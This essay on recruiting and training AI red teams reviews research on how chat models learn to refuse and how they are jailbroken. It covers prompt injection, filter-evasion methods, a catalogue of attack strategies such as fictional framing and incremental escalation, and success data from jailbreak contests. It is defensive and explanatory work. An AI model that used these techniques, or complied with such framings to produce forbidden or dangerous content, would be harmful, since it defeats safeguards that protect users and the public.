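# Staffing and training AI red teams to build, recognise and record jailbreaks

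## What an AI red team does and which jobs it has to fill

An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system with its owner's permission, to find failures before someone else does. Its members, called red teamers, may work for a salary, on contract, for a prize or for nothing. Their usual target is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word fragment after another, or a product built on one, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or software that reads a company's email. They look for failures ranging from insults and leaked personal data to usable help with a weapon. Most attacks consist of ordinary sentences, so a red team can recruit well outside computer security, and it is not obvious whom it should recruit.

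### How a chat model learns to refuse

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sets out, in order, the stages in which developers build a chat model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection and acquires general knowledge, some of it dangerous. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample requests and good answers so that it responds to instructions. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated highly. The model learns to refuse at this stage because raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making poison. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse those attacks.

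These steps all teach the model to refuse by example but leave the dangerous knowledge in place, so the model can still fail to refuse requests that the examples didn't cover. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis, traced the failures to two causes. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set those aims against each other. Pre-training also covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a harmful request in a form it was never taught to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, which this gap in coverage would explain. Adversarial training helps, but developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against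 it.

Developers put filters around the model, which are separate programs that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, had one filter for the user's message and another for the model's answer, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways to get past these filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, so that nothing in it triggered the input filter. An attacker could also have the model answer in substitute words that look harmless without the question. The paper's remedy was a filter that reads the question and answer together.

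The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for the 2025 system, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks no red teamer found a single method that drew full answers to all eight test questions. That is a good result, but how much it shows depends a good deal on who the red teamers were. According to a footnote, an intermediate version had also withstood everyone in Anthropic's bounty programme before expert red teamers from outside the programme broke it, with much effort and automated tools.

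### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Suppose a school's AI homework tutor must never give pupils a finished answer. A pupil asks for one and gets only a hint. The pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, and the tutor writes a play that contains the solution. This example is harmless, but many serious jailbreaks also work by requesting forbidden content in a permitted form.

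Prompt injection works through the material a model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never talks to the model, but the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can always rephrase.

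Developers combine training and filters because each is imperfect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. It also reports that prompt injection still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across a range of malicious requests) in every system the institute had tested. The effort needed to find them had grown, however. One system took 10 minutes of expert time and a publicly known method, while another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new method.

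By July 2026, some developers' models were much harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it broke two of them for under $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for the other two and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. These results are consistent with the British finding because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker with a toolkit, whereas the institute used specialists who could devise new attacks.

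### From war games to plain English

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a table-top war game with blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. By the 1990s, organisations were hiring expert "tiger teams" for similar work. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

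Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the older practice, which questioned a plan and its assumptions before anyone built anything. AI red teams mostly hunt for flaws in a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want mixed teams, in which technical staff probe the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field where the model is used assess real-world effects. They argue from history and practice, and do not measure whether mixed teams find more problems.

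The move to ordinary language changed who could take part. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes red teamers in computer security as people with offensive hacking skills who try to get into a particular system. Attacking a chatbot requires only a text box, so Verma and colleagues treat the prompt as the widest point of attack, open to anyone. Not everyone will do it well, though. FAR.AI could assemble some of its successful attacks from material that takes about fifteen minutes to find online, but for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

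A less noticed change is that success is harder to judge. Access to a network is itself proof that an intruder succeeded, but when a model produces a paragraph of text, somebody has to decide whether it broke a rule and whether it would matter if it had. CSET lists what it means to "break" a model among the field's open questions.

### Four tasks

Red teaming an AI system involves at least four tasks: constructing an attack, recognising an attack in a transcript, judging how harmful the result is, and recording it. Job advertisements tend to combine them under one title, though there is no strong reason to expect one person to have the skills for all four.

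Persistence and a feel for the model help in building jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes red teamers who start over with a slightly different approach when they sense a refusal coming, or keep pushing when they sense that the model is about to comply.

Recognising a jailbreak takes skill in reading, because the reviewer sees only the text and has to infer its purpose. Verma and colleagues give the example of encryption code, which a security developer and a criminal might request in the same words. An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocuous questions and ask them in separate conversations, so that no single transcript reveals much. Reviewers often disagree about what a transcript shows, perhaps partly for these reasons.

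Judging harm usually requires knowledge of the subject. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that may explain what medicines are for but must not advise individual customers what to take. The chain hires a novelist who is very good at attacking it. After forty messages of a family saga, she gets the chatbot, playing the family doctor, to state the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. In another conversation, when she says she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks about her sore knee, it recommends ibuprofen. She rates the first result severe, because the chatbot had refused her eleven times, and the second trivial. A pharmacist would reverse the ratings, because the paracetamol dose is printed on every box, while taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. But the pharmacist may not be able to get past the chatbot's refusals herself.

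The same difficulty arises outside the invented pharmacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about warfarin for a 75-year-old with kidney disease, where even an experienced doctor needs time to check the answer. NVIDIA's researchers divide the work similarly. Weighing the impact of attacks on a system's security requires people with a security background, and judging harmful content requires ethics staff, lawyers or other specialists. The novelist can still contribute to the verdict because she knows how hard each failure was to produce, and NVIDIA notes that a harm that appears after one short sentence is often more worrying than one that took long manipulation.

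In Anthropic's trials, described by Cunningham and colleagues, the attackers did none of the grading. A language model wrote a marking scheme for each test question, and further model calls scored the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. The number of successful attacks therefore depends on the choice of thresholds as well as on the attackers' skill.

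A model can also comply with a jailbreak but give a poor answer. When the same researchers applied two disguising attacks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The UK AI Security Institute similarly cautions that a model's compliance in its own tests does not establish that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

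Recording turns this work into findings. A finding documents one failure, the steps that produced it and its likely consequences. Developers need findings for adversarial training, and engineers need them to check that a repair holds. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming performative unless someone tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and tests the fixes. The person who writes the record also has to decide how much hazardous detail, such as the working prompt or the harmful output, each group of readers should see. That decision takes discretion, and skill at breaking models doesn't show that a person has it.

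### What red teaming is not

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, so anyone can repeat it and compare models. Verma and colleagues compare benchmarking to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. NVIDIA does roughly the latter with garak, its free testing tool, which stores an attack found in one model and tries it on others.

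A low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, because a developer can patch the model against published questions. Red teaming likewise can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none, according to CSET.

Official guidance on benchmarking has begun to appear. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Guidance on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that no best practices for red teaming existed. Benchmarking and red teaming overlap somewhat, however. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, is a benchmark built from attacks. It automatically recombines known attack components and scores every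 model under the same conditions.

Monitoring real users is also separate from red teaming. Red teamers work with permission and know their own intentions, while a monitoring team has to guess the intentions of strangers, most of whom mean no harm. Monitoring also runs continuously, whereas CSET describes a red-teaming exercise as a snapshot of a model at one moment. It can catch an attack in preparation. David C recommends that operators log inputs, outputs and failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Of the four tasks, monitoring mostly involves recognition, so a company that moves its best attackers into it may be wasting their skills.

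### What evidence there is on staffing and training

Evidence on whom to hire and how to train them is scattered, and each kind covers only part of the work. Interviews with practitioners describe how red teamers think and what they believe made them good, including habits that logs don't capture, but a successful attacker can be wrong about why they succeeded. Contest records are better on that point because they contain actual attempts and their outcomes. However, they show only who built successful attacks under one set of rules, among people who chose to enter, and almost nothing about who would have judged or recorded the results well.

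Only experiments can show that training causes improvement. If researchers randomly assign who takes a course, they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the course, at least on the task they set. Transcripts that several readers have labelled independently are useful for studying how well people recognise jailbreaks. They show how often readers agree and, where the correct label is known, how often readers are right.

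Organisations' own accounts, such as Microsoft's description of its red team, show what employers do. They are valuable because companies publish little about their testing, a complaint also raised at CSET's workshop. But they seldom include a comparison group, and the employer is reporting on itself. Guidance on keeping records should count as evidence of good practice only if someone has checked that teams that follow it produce better records than teams that do not.

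## What red teamers say the work requires: interview studies

Four research teams have interviewed people who attack AI systems about how they do it and what the work demands. The interviewees were few and in some ways unusual, so it matters who they were.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

The earliest study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), is based on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others (snowball sampling). Most of the 28 attacked models in their own time. Their jobs ranged from research scientist and penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with permission) to game designer, artist and stock-keeper at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked them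 to attack a model on screen while they talked, then tagged more than 2,000 transcript passages and built categories from the tags. This method, grounded theory, develops a theory from what people report but does not test it.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, whom they also recruited partly through snowball sampling. They were company employees, contractors, university researchers and others whose work involved red teaming, and more than half had done this work for less than a year. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues chose 22 interviewees who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. All had computer science backgrounds, 15 were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

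*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants and on observation of three public events, including the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. Data & Society, a research institute, produced the report with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that helped host the DEF CON event and so had some stake in how it looked.

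Snowball sampling suits a small scene, and one person told Inie and colleagues that this one amounted to perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. But people recommend those they know and rate highly, so interviewees may share a belief only because they talk to each other. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues avoided personal networks by searching public listings of datasets. They then prioritised the people whose work had the most downloads or citations, which favours academics with a visible publication.

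Most participants in the two studies that report gender were men. Ren and colleagues interviewed two women. Inie and colleagues approached 12 practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to talk. If women in the field work differently from men, these studies probably wouldn't show it.

The studies also didn't measure performance. One man told Inie and colleagues that he couldn't think of a time when his team had failed to make a model misbehave, and the researchers had no way to check. None of the studies compared successful attackers with people who had tried and failed, so a habit that interviewees credit for their success may be just as common among those who failed. The skills listed below are therefore ones that practitioners believe the work requires, and the evidence for a skill is stronger where people in different jobs and countries identified it.

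### A catalogue of attacks from the winter of 2022

Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks they heard about into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five groups. The catalogue is now out of date. During the study, interviewees saw attacks stop working from one week to the next, and by the final version of the paper, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models.

Language strategies change the form of a request but not its content. An attacker might put the request into computer code or a simple encoding, adjust its style, or word it like an instruction from the developer. The researchers placed prompt injection in this group. Rhetorical strategies are ones a manipulative person might use on someone else. The attacker gets the model to agree to something small and asks for slightly more each time, or slips the request into an unrelated task. This group also includes what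 the researchers call Socratic questioning, in which the attacker asks neutral, rather naive questions that allude to a nationality or religion to see whether the model supplies the stereotype.

In possible-worlds strategies, the attacker describes a setting with different rules, such as an imaginary computer on which every program works. In fictionalising strategies, the attacker uses a genre found in the model's training text, such as a poem or a forum post, or gives the model a character to play. The homework tutor that gives away an answer by writing a play falls into this group. Finally, stratagems depend on some knowledge of how models work. An attacker can repeat a request, because a model's output is partly random, or ask the model how to rephrase a request that it has refused.

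The researchers think techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies, and the history of prompt injection seems to support this. One interviewee wondered whether prompt injection had been useful only from early to late 2022, because the classic wording had no effect on a newer model. That wording may well have stopped working, but Bengio and colleagues reported that prompt injection itself still worked in 2025. Someone who had memorised the 35 techniques would soon have had to learn new ones, while the strategies can still suggest where to look.

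### The skills that interviewees describe

Six skills recur in the interviews. The best supported, forming guesses about a model and testing them, comes up in all four studies. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues that he could judge in a moment which techniques would work. Another distrusted such confidence and compared his methods to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. A few had found ways to make their guessing more systematic. One wrote the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) himself and put a known answer in it, so that he could tell a real leak from an invented one. Another proposed a grid with types of attack along one side and attributes such as age, gender and race along the other, to show where the model failed most. A safety researcher's working day, as he described it to Ren and colleagues, follows a similar pattern: he reads about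 new threats, designs a test, watches the system respond and writes up the result.

The interviews by Inie and colleagues strongly support the need for command of language, since all the interviewees adjusted the style of their prompts in some way. One wrote as a professor would to a student, with correct spelling and capitals, because he had found that such details mattered. Another tried every synonym he could think of. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviews with dataset makers suggest that one language may not be enough. One interviewee said that a model which is safe in any single language can fail when a sentence switches between several. Another had asked a model in English and in Chinese whether long phone use harms the eyes. The English answer was a sarcastic warning of certain blindness, and the Chinese answer was to stop worrying and carry on.

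The evidence that red teamers need persistence comes mainly from the 2022 interviews. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and one described slipping into a trance of trial and error for an hour or two. But they also knew when to give up on a conversation. One explained that once a model has started putting werewolves in a story, the only remedy is to go back to a point before the werewolves. So the skill seems to be persisting with the goal while being ready to abandon any particular approach. It matters less to people who test models with single messages, as 19 of the 22 dataset makers did. One of the other three had studied requests that a model refuses when asked outright but grants after a gradual conversation, which suggests that single-message tests miss some failures.

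The studies differ on how much red teamers need to know about the software around a model. Inie and colleagues stress that attacking a chatbot needs no computing knowledge, although some of their techniques exploit the way software cuts text into fragments or marks the end of a user's message. The company red teamers in China needed much more technical knowledge. One team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting product and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. Another tested a virtual fitting room by simulating crowds of users and weak network connections. The difference probably comes from the targets. A chat window exposes little besides the model, while a finished product is connected to databases, sensors and other programs, and an attacker who ignores them will miss the failures they make possible.

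Practitioners in three of the studies also say that red teamers need to know the subject a harm involves, often because they lacked that knowledge themselves. A machine-learning researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that only a professional could say whether a model's instructions for poison gas were accurate. Another pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fiction that endangers nobody. A third could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research. None of the 22 people interviewed had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. By contrast, the organisers of one public event that Singh and colleagues describe had state and local election officials assess five models' answers about elections, alongside specialists in AI and elections.

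Experts in a subject may still not know how people behave with a chatbot. An engineer at a company building a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that the company had brought in psychologists. Their questionnaires were sound by clinical standards, but users grew confused or impatient when a machine gave them the questions. Red teamers may know little about the users either. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the answers were vague: teenagers, people who believe things easily, the customers of an online shop.

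Almost everyone in the early scene learned from peers. One interviewee compared the group chats to improvised comedy, in which everyone plays with the same idea in turn. Some professionals admitted to Inie and colleagues that they had begun with methods from academic papers, then started over and did what Twitter users were doing. In China, one red teamer discovered that ChatGPT could rewrite one false story into many convincing versions, and his whole team adopted the method.

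Borrowing prompts also spreads mistakes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm along with its prompts. One interviewee examined a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same few. Poor notes also limit what red teamers can pass on to peers. Most of the 28 early red teamers had no system for tracking their prompts or results, and many thought they should have one.

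### Would literary scholars be good at this?

By a rough count, seven of the 12 strategies in the 2022 catalogue rely on style, persuasion, genre, character or narrative, all of which are studied in English departments. Literary scholars spend years studying how a genre permits statements that would be unacceptable elsewhere, and how the choice of speaker changes what a sentence commits anyone to. A jailbreak that asks for forbidden content in the form of a play exploits both. One person told Inie and colleagues that attacks which rely on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast those that order a model to ignore its instructions. If he was right, a literary scholar's skill with ambiguity should become more valuable as developers block the cruder attacks.

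The same study contains good reasons for doubt. Most of the people who devised these attacks were engineers, programmers or researchers, and the job titles listed include no obvious literary scholar, so literary training can't be necessary. The researchers also named the strategies afterwards. A programmer who gets past a refusal by asking for a poem has used a genre, but he may know nothing about poetry except that the trick works. Interpreting a text is a different skill from writing one, and plenty of critics can explain how Jane Austen's irony works without being able to write that way themselves.

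The one direct proposal for such collaboration came from an interviewee of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who was discussing how to classify harm, not how to attack. He thought humanities and social science scholars would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists are, though his own example, the poison gas, calls for a chemist. His proposal may still have merit, because close reading seems more useful for recognising attacks than for building them. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a locksmith trains an apprentice, then keeps asking for a more exact account of one lock. A reader who habitually asks what each detail contributes to a story may notice sooner that the details about the lock no longer contribute anything.

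None of the four studies tested this conjecture. A fair test would give literature graduates and programmers the same practice, models and time, and would score attacking models and recognising jailbreaks separately. Until someone runs this test, a literature degree is a good reason to invite an applicant to a trial task, but not to waive the task.

### Exploration, classification or something wider

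Interviewees in these studies disagree about what kind of activity red teaming is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues counted 20 who saw it as exploration and two who saw it as classification. The first group sees the possible prompts as a space too large to search completely, and tries to find the places where a model fails. They judge their work by the attack success rate, how much of the space they have covered, and how varied the successful prompts are. The other two start from a definition of a harm, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, and check outputs against it. They judge their work by agreement with correct labels, for example with an F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most of the harmful cases and raises few false alarms.

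Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training. They trace exploration to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, and classification to the study of language processing. Their data fit this poorly, because 14 of the 22 gave language models or language processing as their expertise but only two people held the classification view. At least 12 language specialists must therefore have counted as explorers. The type of project may explain the split better, since the two who held the classification view had worked on contradictions in dialogue and on hate speech, where labels already existed.

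In practice, each view depends on the other. Explorers have to classify outputs as harmful or not before they can report an attack success rate, and classifiers, even with a perfect definition, need somebody to find the prompts that produce the harm. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody can judge an infinite number of outputs one by one, so somebody has to group them into desirable and undesirable kinds. The disagreement does matter for hiring, because exploration calls for inventive people and classification calls for people who apply a definition consistently.

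Singh and colleagues consider both views too narrow. They see older forms of red teaming, in the military and in computer security, as sharing an emphasis on critical thinking about why complicated systems fail, including the routines of the organisation that built them. (The US military's red-team handbook has also gone by the title *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.) One of their interviewees said that red teaming of generative AI looks a lot like ordinary quality testing. They think a red teamer should be able to ask why a company tested a product so late, or whether it should have built the product at all. This view is close to the complaint of Majumdar and colleagues, but neither has been tested, and Singh and colleagues also assume that the employer wants to hear the answers.

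### How organisations waste the skill they have

Many of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had employers who did not. Besides the psychological strain of the work, the researchers describe three obstacles they call resistance, inertia and "mediocracy", their word for settling for the minimum.

Red teamers meet resistance when a finding would be expensive to act on. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software existed, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design means rebuilding the product. In two cases, managers discouraged red teams that had the skill to find serious flaws. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted to the red team that it should let the blue team (the defenders) win, to avoid trouble later. The team that broke into the weather product had also made it produce invented disasters.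 The managers at first thought these might work as social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to close the hole.

Red teamers' low status makes this worse. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another team, all the attackers were part-time interns. A junior employee who finds an architectural flaw needs someone senior to insist on fixing it, but rarely has such an ally.

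One researcher observed that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so try attacks that those colleagues have already prepared for. A manager elsewhere told testers to use their imagination and skip any method documented online, because the engineers would already have fixed it. That assumption is unsafe, since FAR.AI succeeded with published material. A tester who follows the manager's rule concentrates on new methods and leaves the most likely attacks untried.

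Mediocracy is the most mechanical form of classification. A risk management expert invited to test a government project's chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. On a social media platform, four people each watched for a share of a keyword list, and their meetings covered nothing else. A model that gave dangerous advice in ordinary words would pass such a test, which also makes little use of a tester's command of language or knowledge of harm. An engineer at an online retailer explained the reasoning behind this approach. Her company did not want to be the least compliant firm in its industry but was content to be the second least, since regulators would go after the worst.

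These accounts come from 17 people, most of them young and most on the losing side of the disputes they describe. Their managers might tell it differently. The keyword lists may also be due in large part to Chinese regulation. But late testing, junior staff and expensive repairs are hardly unique to China, and the accounts are specific enough that managers elsewhere can check for the same problems.

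Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers throughout development and connecting them with research on users. Earlier testing should reduce resistance, because a design is easier to change before anyone has built it. But it could easily increase inertia, since red teamers who sit with the developers for a year will learn to think like them. To counter this, the researchers suggest involving people from outside the organisation. The two remedies would work best together, with permanent staff influencing the design early and outsiders joining late, without knowing how the model was supposed to behave. No one has measured whether either remedy leads to more findings or more repairs.

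## What contest records show about who succeeds

Contest organisers set many people the same tasks and log what they type, so contest records include the people who failed, whom the interview studies left out. Most of these events use a format from computer security called capture the flag, in which a player proves that an attack worked by producing a secret string (the flag). For example, the organisers might put the flag in a chatbot's instructions, tell the chatbot never to reveal it, and invite players to extract it. A program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge how harmful an output is.

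### The Crucible records

The most informative records come from Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. An attempt was a single message to the model. In some challenges, players had to extract a flag hidden in the model's instructions. In others, they had to make the model repeat a set phrase, reveal a private database table, or run commands it was supposed to refuse.

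Only 1.97% of the messages succeeded, but players solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. The second figure treats one player's work on one challenge as a single case, however many messages it took, and 3,233 of the 6,627 cases ended in a solution. Both percentages are accurate, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is based on messages or cases.

On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. This may reflect limited effort rather than a lack of talent, since the median user tried two challenges and sent 18 messages in all. Some were probably conference attendees who took a quick look and left. Two conferences had used Crucible for official competitions, one of them in Singapore, and more users connected from Singapore than from any other country. One user sent 37,698 messages, or 17.6% of the total.

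The challenges varied just as much in difficulty. On the easiest, 87 of 92 players succeeded. On brig1, one of the hardest, only 14 of 311 did, although players sent it 55,201 messages, more than a quarter of all messages in the dataset.

### How far persistence goes

If every message had the same 1.97% chance of success, whatever had come before, the chance that *n* messages in a row all fail would be 0.9803ⁿ. The chance of at least one success would then be 1 − 0.9803ⁿ. This is 30% for 18 messages, passes 50% at 35 messages, and reaches 86% at 100 messages and 99% at about 230.

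The formula's apparent fit with the records is largely a coincidence. It gives an even chance of success after 35 messages, and players sent an average of 32 messages per challenge and solved just under half of the challenges. But Brig1 accounted for a quarter of the messages and almost none of the successes. Without it, the success rate rises to about 2.6%, and the formula gives an even chance after 26 messages.

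The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. Players and challenges differ, so a long run of failures suggests that the challenge is hard or the player's approach is wrong. If half the players in a contest succeeded with 4% of their messages and the other half never succeeded, the average would be 2%, as on Crucible. But only 38% of the players would have succeeded after 35 messages, and more messages could not raise that above 50%.

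Players can learn from refusals, which often show which part of a request caused them, so a player's thirtieth message may be much better than the first. Sending small variations on one bad idea helps less, because they tend to fail for the same reason. Players also stop when they succeed and give up when they are getting nowhere, so the number of attempts is partly a result of success or failure. On Crucible, the median time spent on a challenge was 22 minutes for people who solved it and 42 minutes for people who did not.

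Persistence is worth less to an employer when messages are expensive or limited. Mulla and colleagues describe a player who got a flag in 12 messages by disguising the request as a guessing game, and an automated session that succeeded at message 614. The two results are equally good if messages are free and unlimited, but if the target's operator limits how many requests a user can send, the automated attacker may never reach message 614.

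### Does automation beat people?

Crucible has a chat window and a programming interface with sample code. Its logs do not record which attempts came from programs, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They divided the logs into sessions, each consisting of one user's messages to one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They classified the obvious cases by simple rules, counting a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer messages. They labelled another 159 sessions by hand. They then trained a classifier on features such as the number of messages and the regularity of their timing, and had two language models read the suspicious sessions more closely.

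This process marked 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. One model flagged 580 sessions and the other 881, so their results differed on at least 301. The researchers acknowledge that they probably mistook some people with a steady rhythm for programs.

They then compared how often players solved a challenge with and without automation:

| How the player worked on a challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
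| Entirely by hand | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Entirely automated (part of the 347) | 160 | 76.9% |
| Mixed (part of the 347) | 187 | 63.1% |

The paper's summary gives 5.2% as the share of users who used automation, but the 347 automated cases are 5.2% of all cases, and the number of users involved is unclear. Because automation was rare, people working entirely by hand still produced more than 92% of the solutions.

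Successful manual attempts were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues report this as 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of those medians is nearly eight. They point out that part of the difference is due to selection, because someone who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it.

The paper's figures are too inconsistent to support a division of labour between people and programs. According to the paper, people are better at creative leaps and programs at systematic search, but its timings show that people were 13 minutes faster on systematic search. Programs were 12 minutes faster on challenges that connected the model to other software. For one of those challenges, a chatbot with a film database, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table shows that nobody solved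 it by hand.

The advantage in success rates is more robust. Automated cases had the higher rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some of these had only a handful of automated players. The advantage doesn't come from automated players choosing easier challenges, because the manual success rates, weighted by the mix of challenges that automated players attempted, average about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual average.

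A more serious problem with the comparison is that any player could choose whether to use the sample code. Those who used it were probably better programmers, more experienced or more determined than those who did not, and might have solved more challenges by hand too. The sorting method adds to the bias because it relied heavily on the number of messages, so visitors who sent three messages and left went into the manual group and lowered its average. It would be fairer to compare automated players with people who typed for just as long, but the paper does not do this.

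Mulla and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which a person finds a promising line of attack and a program tries variations on it. In their data, cases that mixed manual and automated work did worse than fully automated ones. This isn't strong evidence against the recommendation, because players whose programs work at once don't need to try anything else, so the mixed cases will tend to include players who got stuck.

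The researchers also had a commercial interest in the answer, because they all worked for Dreadnode, which sells tools for automated attacks. Most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, which were much weaker than the models red teams faced by 2026. Stronger models may have widened or narrowed the gap.

In newer results, software does better than people. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an AI model trained to attack other models substantially outperformed human red teamers on data from a 2025 contest. But an appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are difficult. Open contests attract everyone from experts to beginners, as well as people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. A program may also make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write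 a few, so comparing results per attempt favours the person, while comparing them per hour favours the program. An employer would probably learn more from the cost of each distinct failure found, including wages and computing, but Crucible's published figures do not include it.

The success of automated attacks also depends on the instructions people give them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only its instructions. They adapted instructions that five organisations had written for human red teamers into 45 versions, which named different harms more or less precisely, and ran 22,500 attacks against five models. Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successes than instructions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples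 and less often when they defined the harm. The researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions separately, so something else in the five original texts may explain the results for examples and definitions.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that companies should use automation to make red teamers more skilled, not just to test faster. They compare red teaming to content moderation on social media. Platforms automated moderation partly to save money and expected the remaining moderators to keep up without more support, which contributed to high staff turnover. They also argue that bias and misinformation depend on local context, which standardised attacks can miss. Their case rests on analogy, but the contest format gives some support to the point about context. A program can try 600 variations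 unattended because it can check whether it has obtained a flag, but it would have much more trouble detecting that an answer is unfair to a particular community. Crucible's records therefore give companies good reason to provide red teamers with programming tools, but little reason to replace them with automation.

### HackAPrompt and DEF CON, 2023

Two earlier events were larger but reveal less about individuals. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an online contest in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts against three models. In most of the ten challenges, players had to make a model abandon its assigned task, such as translation, and print a specific phrase. They solved nine challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, in which they could type only emojis.

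Players could test prompts in a practice area before submitting any for points. Of the 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7% succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submitted prompts, mainly because people submitted what had already worked. An applicant's portfolio of successful jailbreaks is similarly selected, so employers should remember that ten successes could have taken twenty attempts or twenty thousand.

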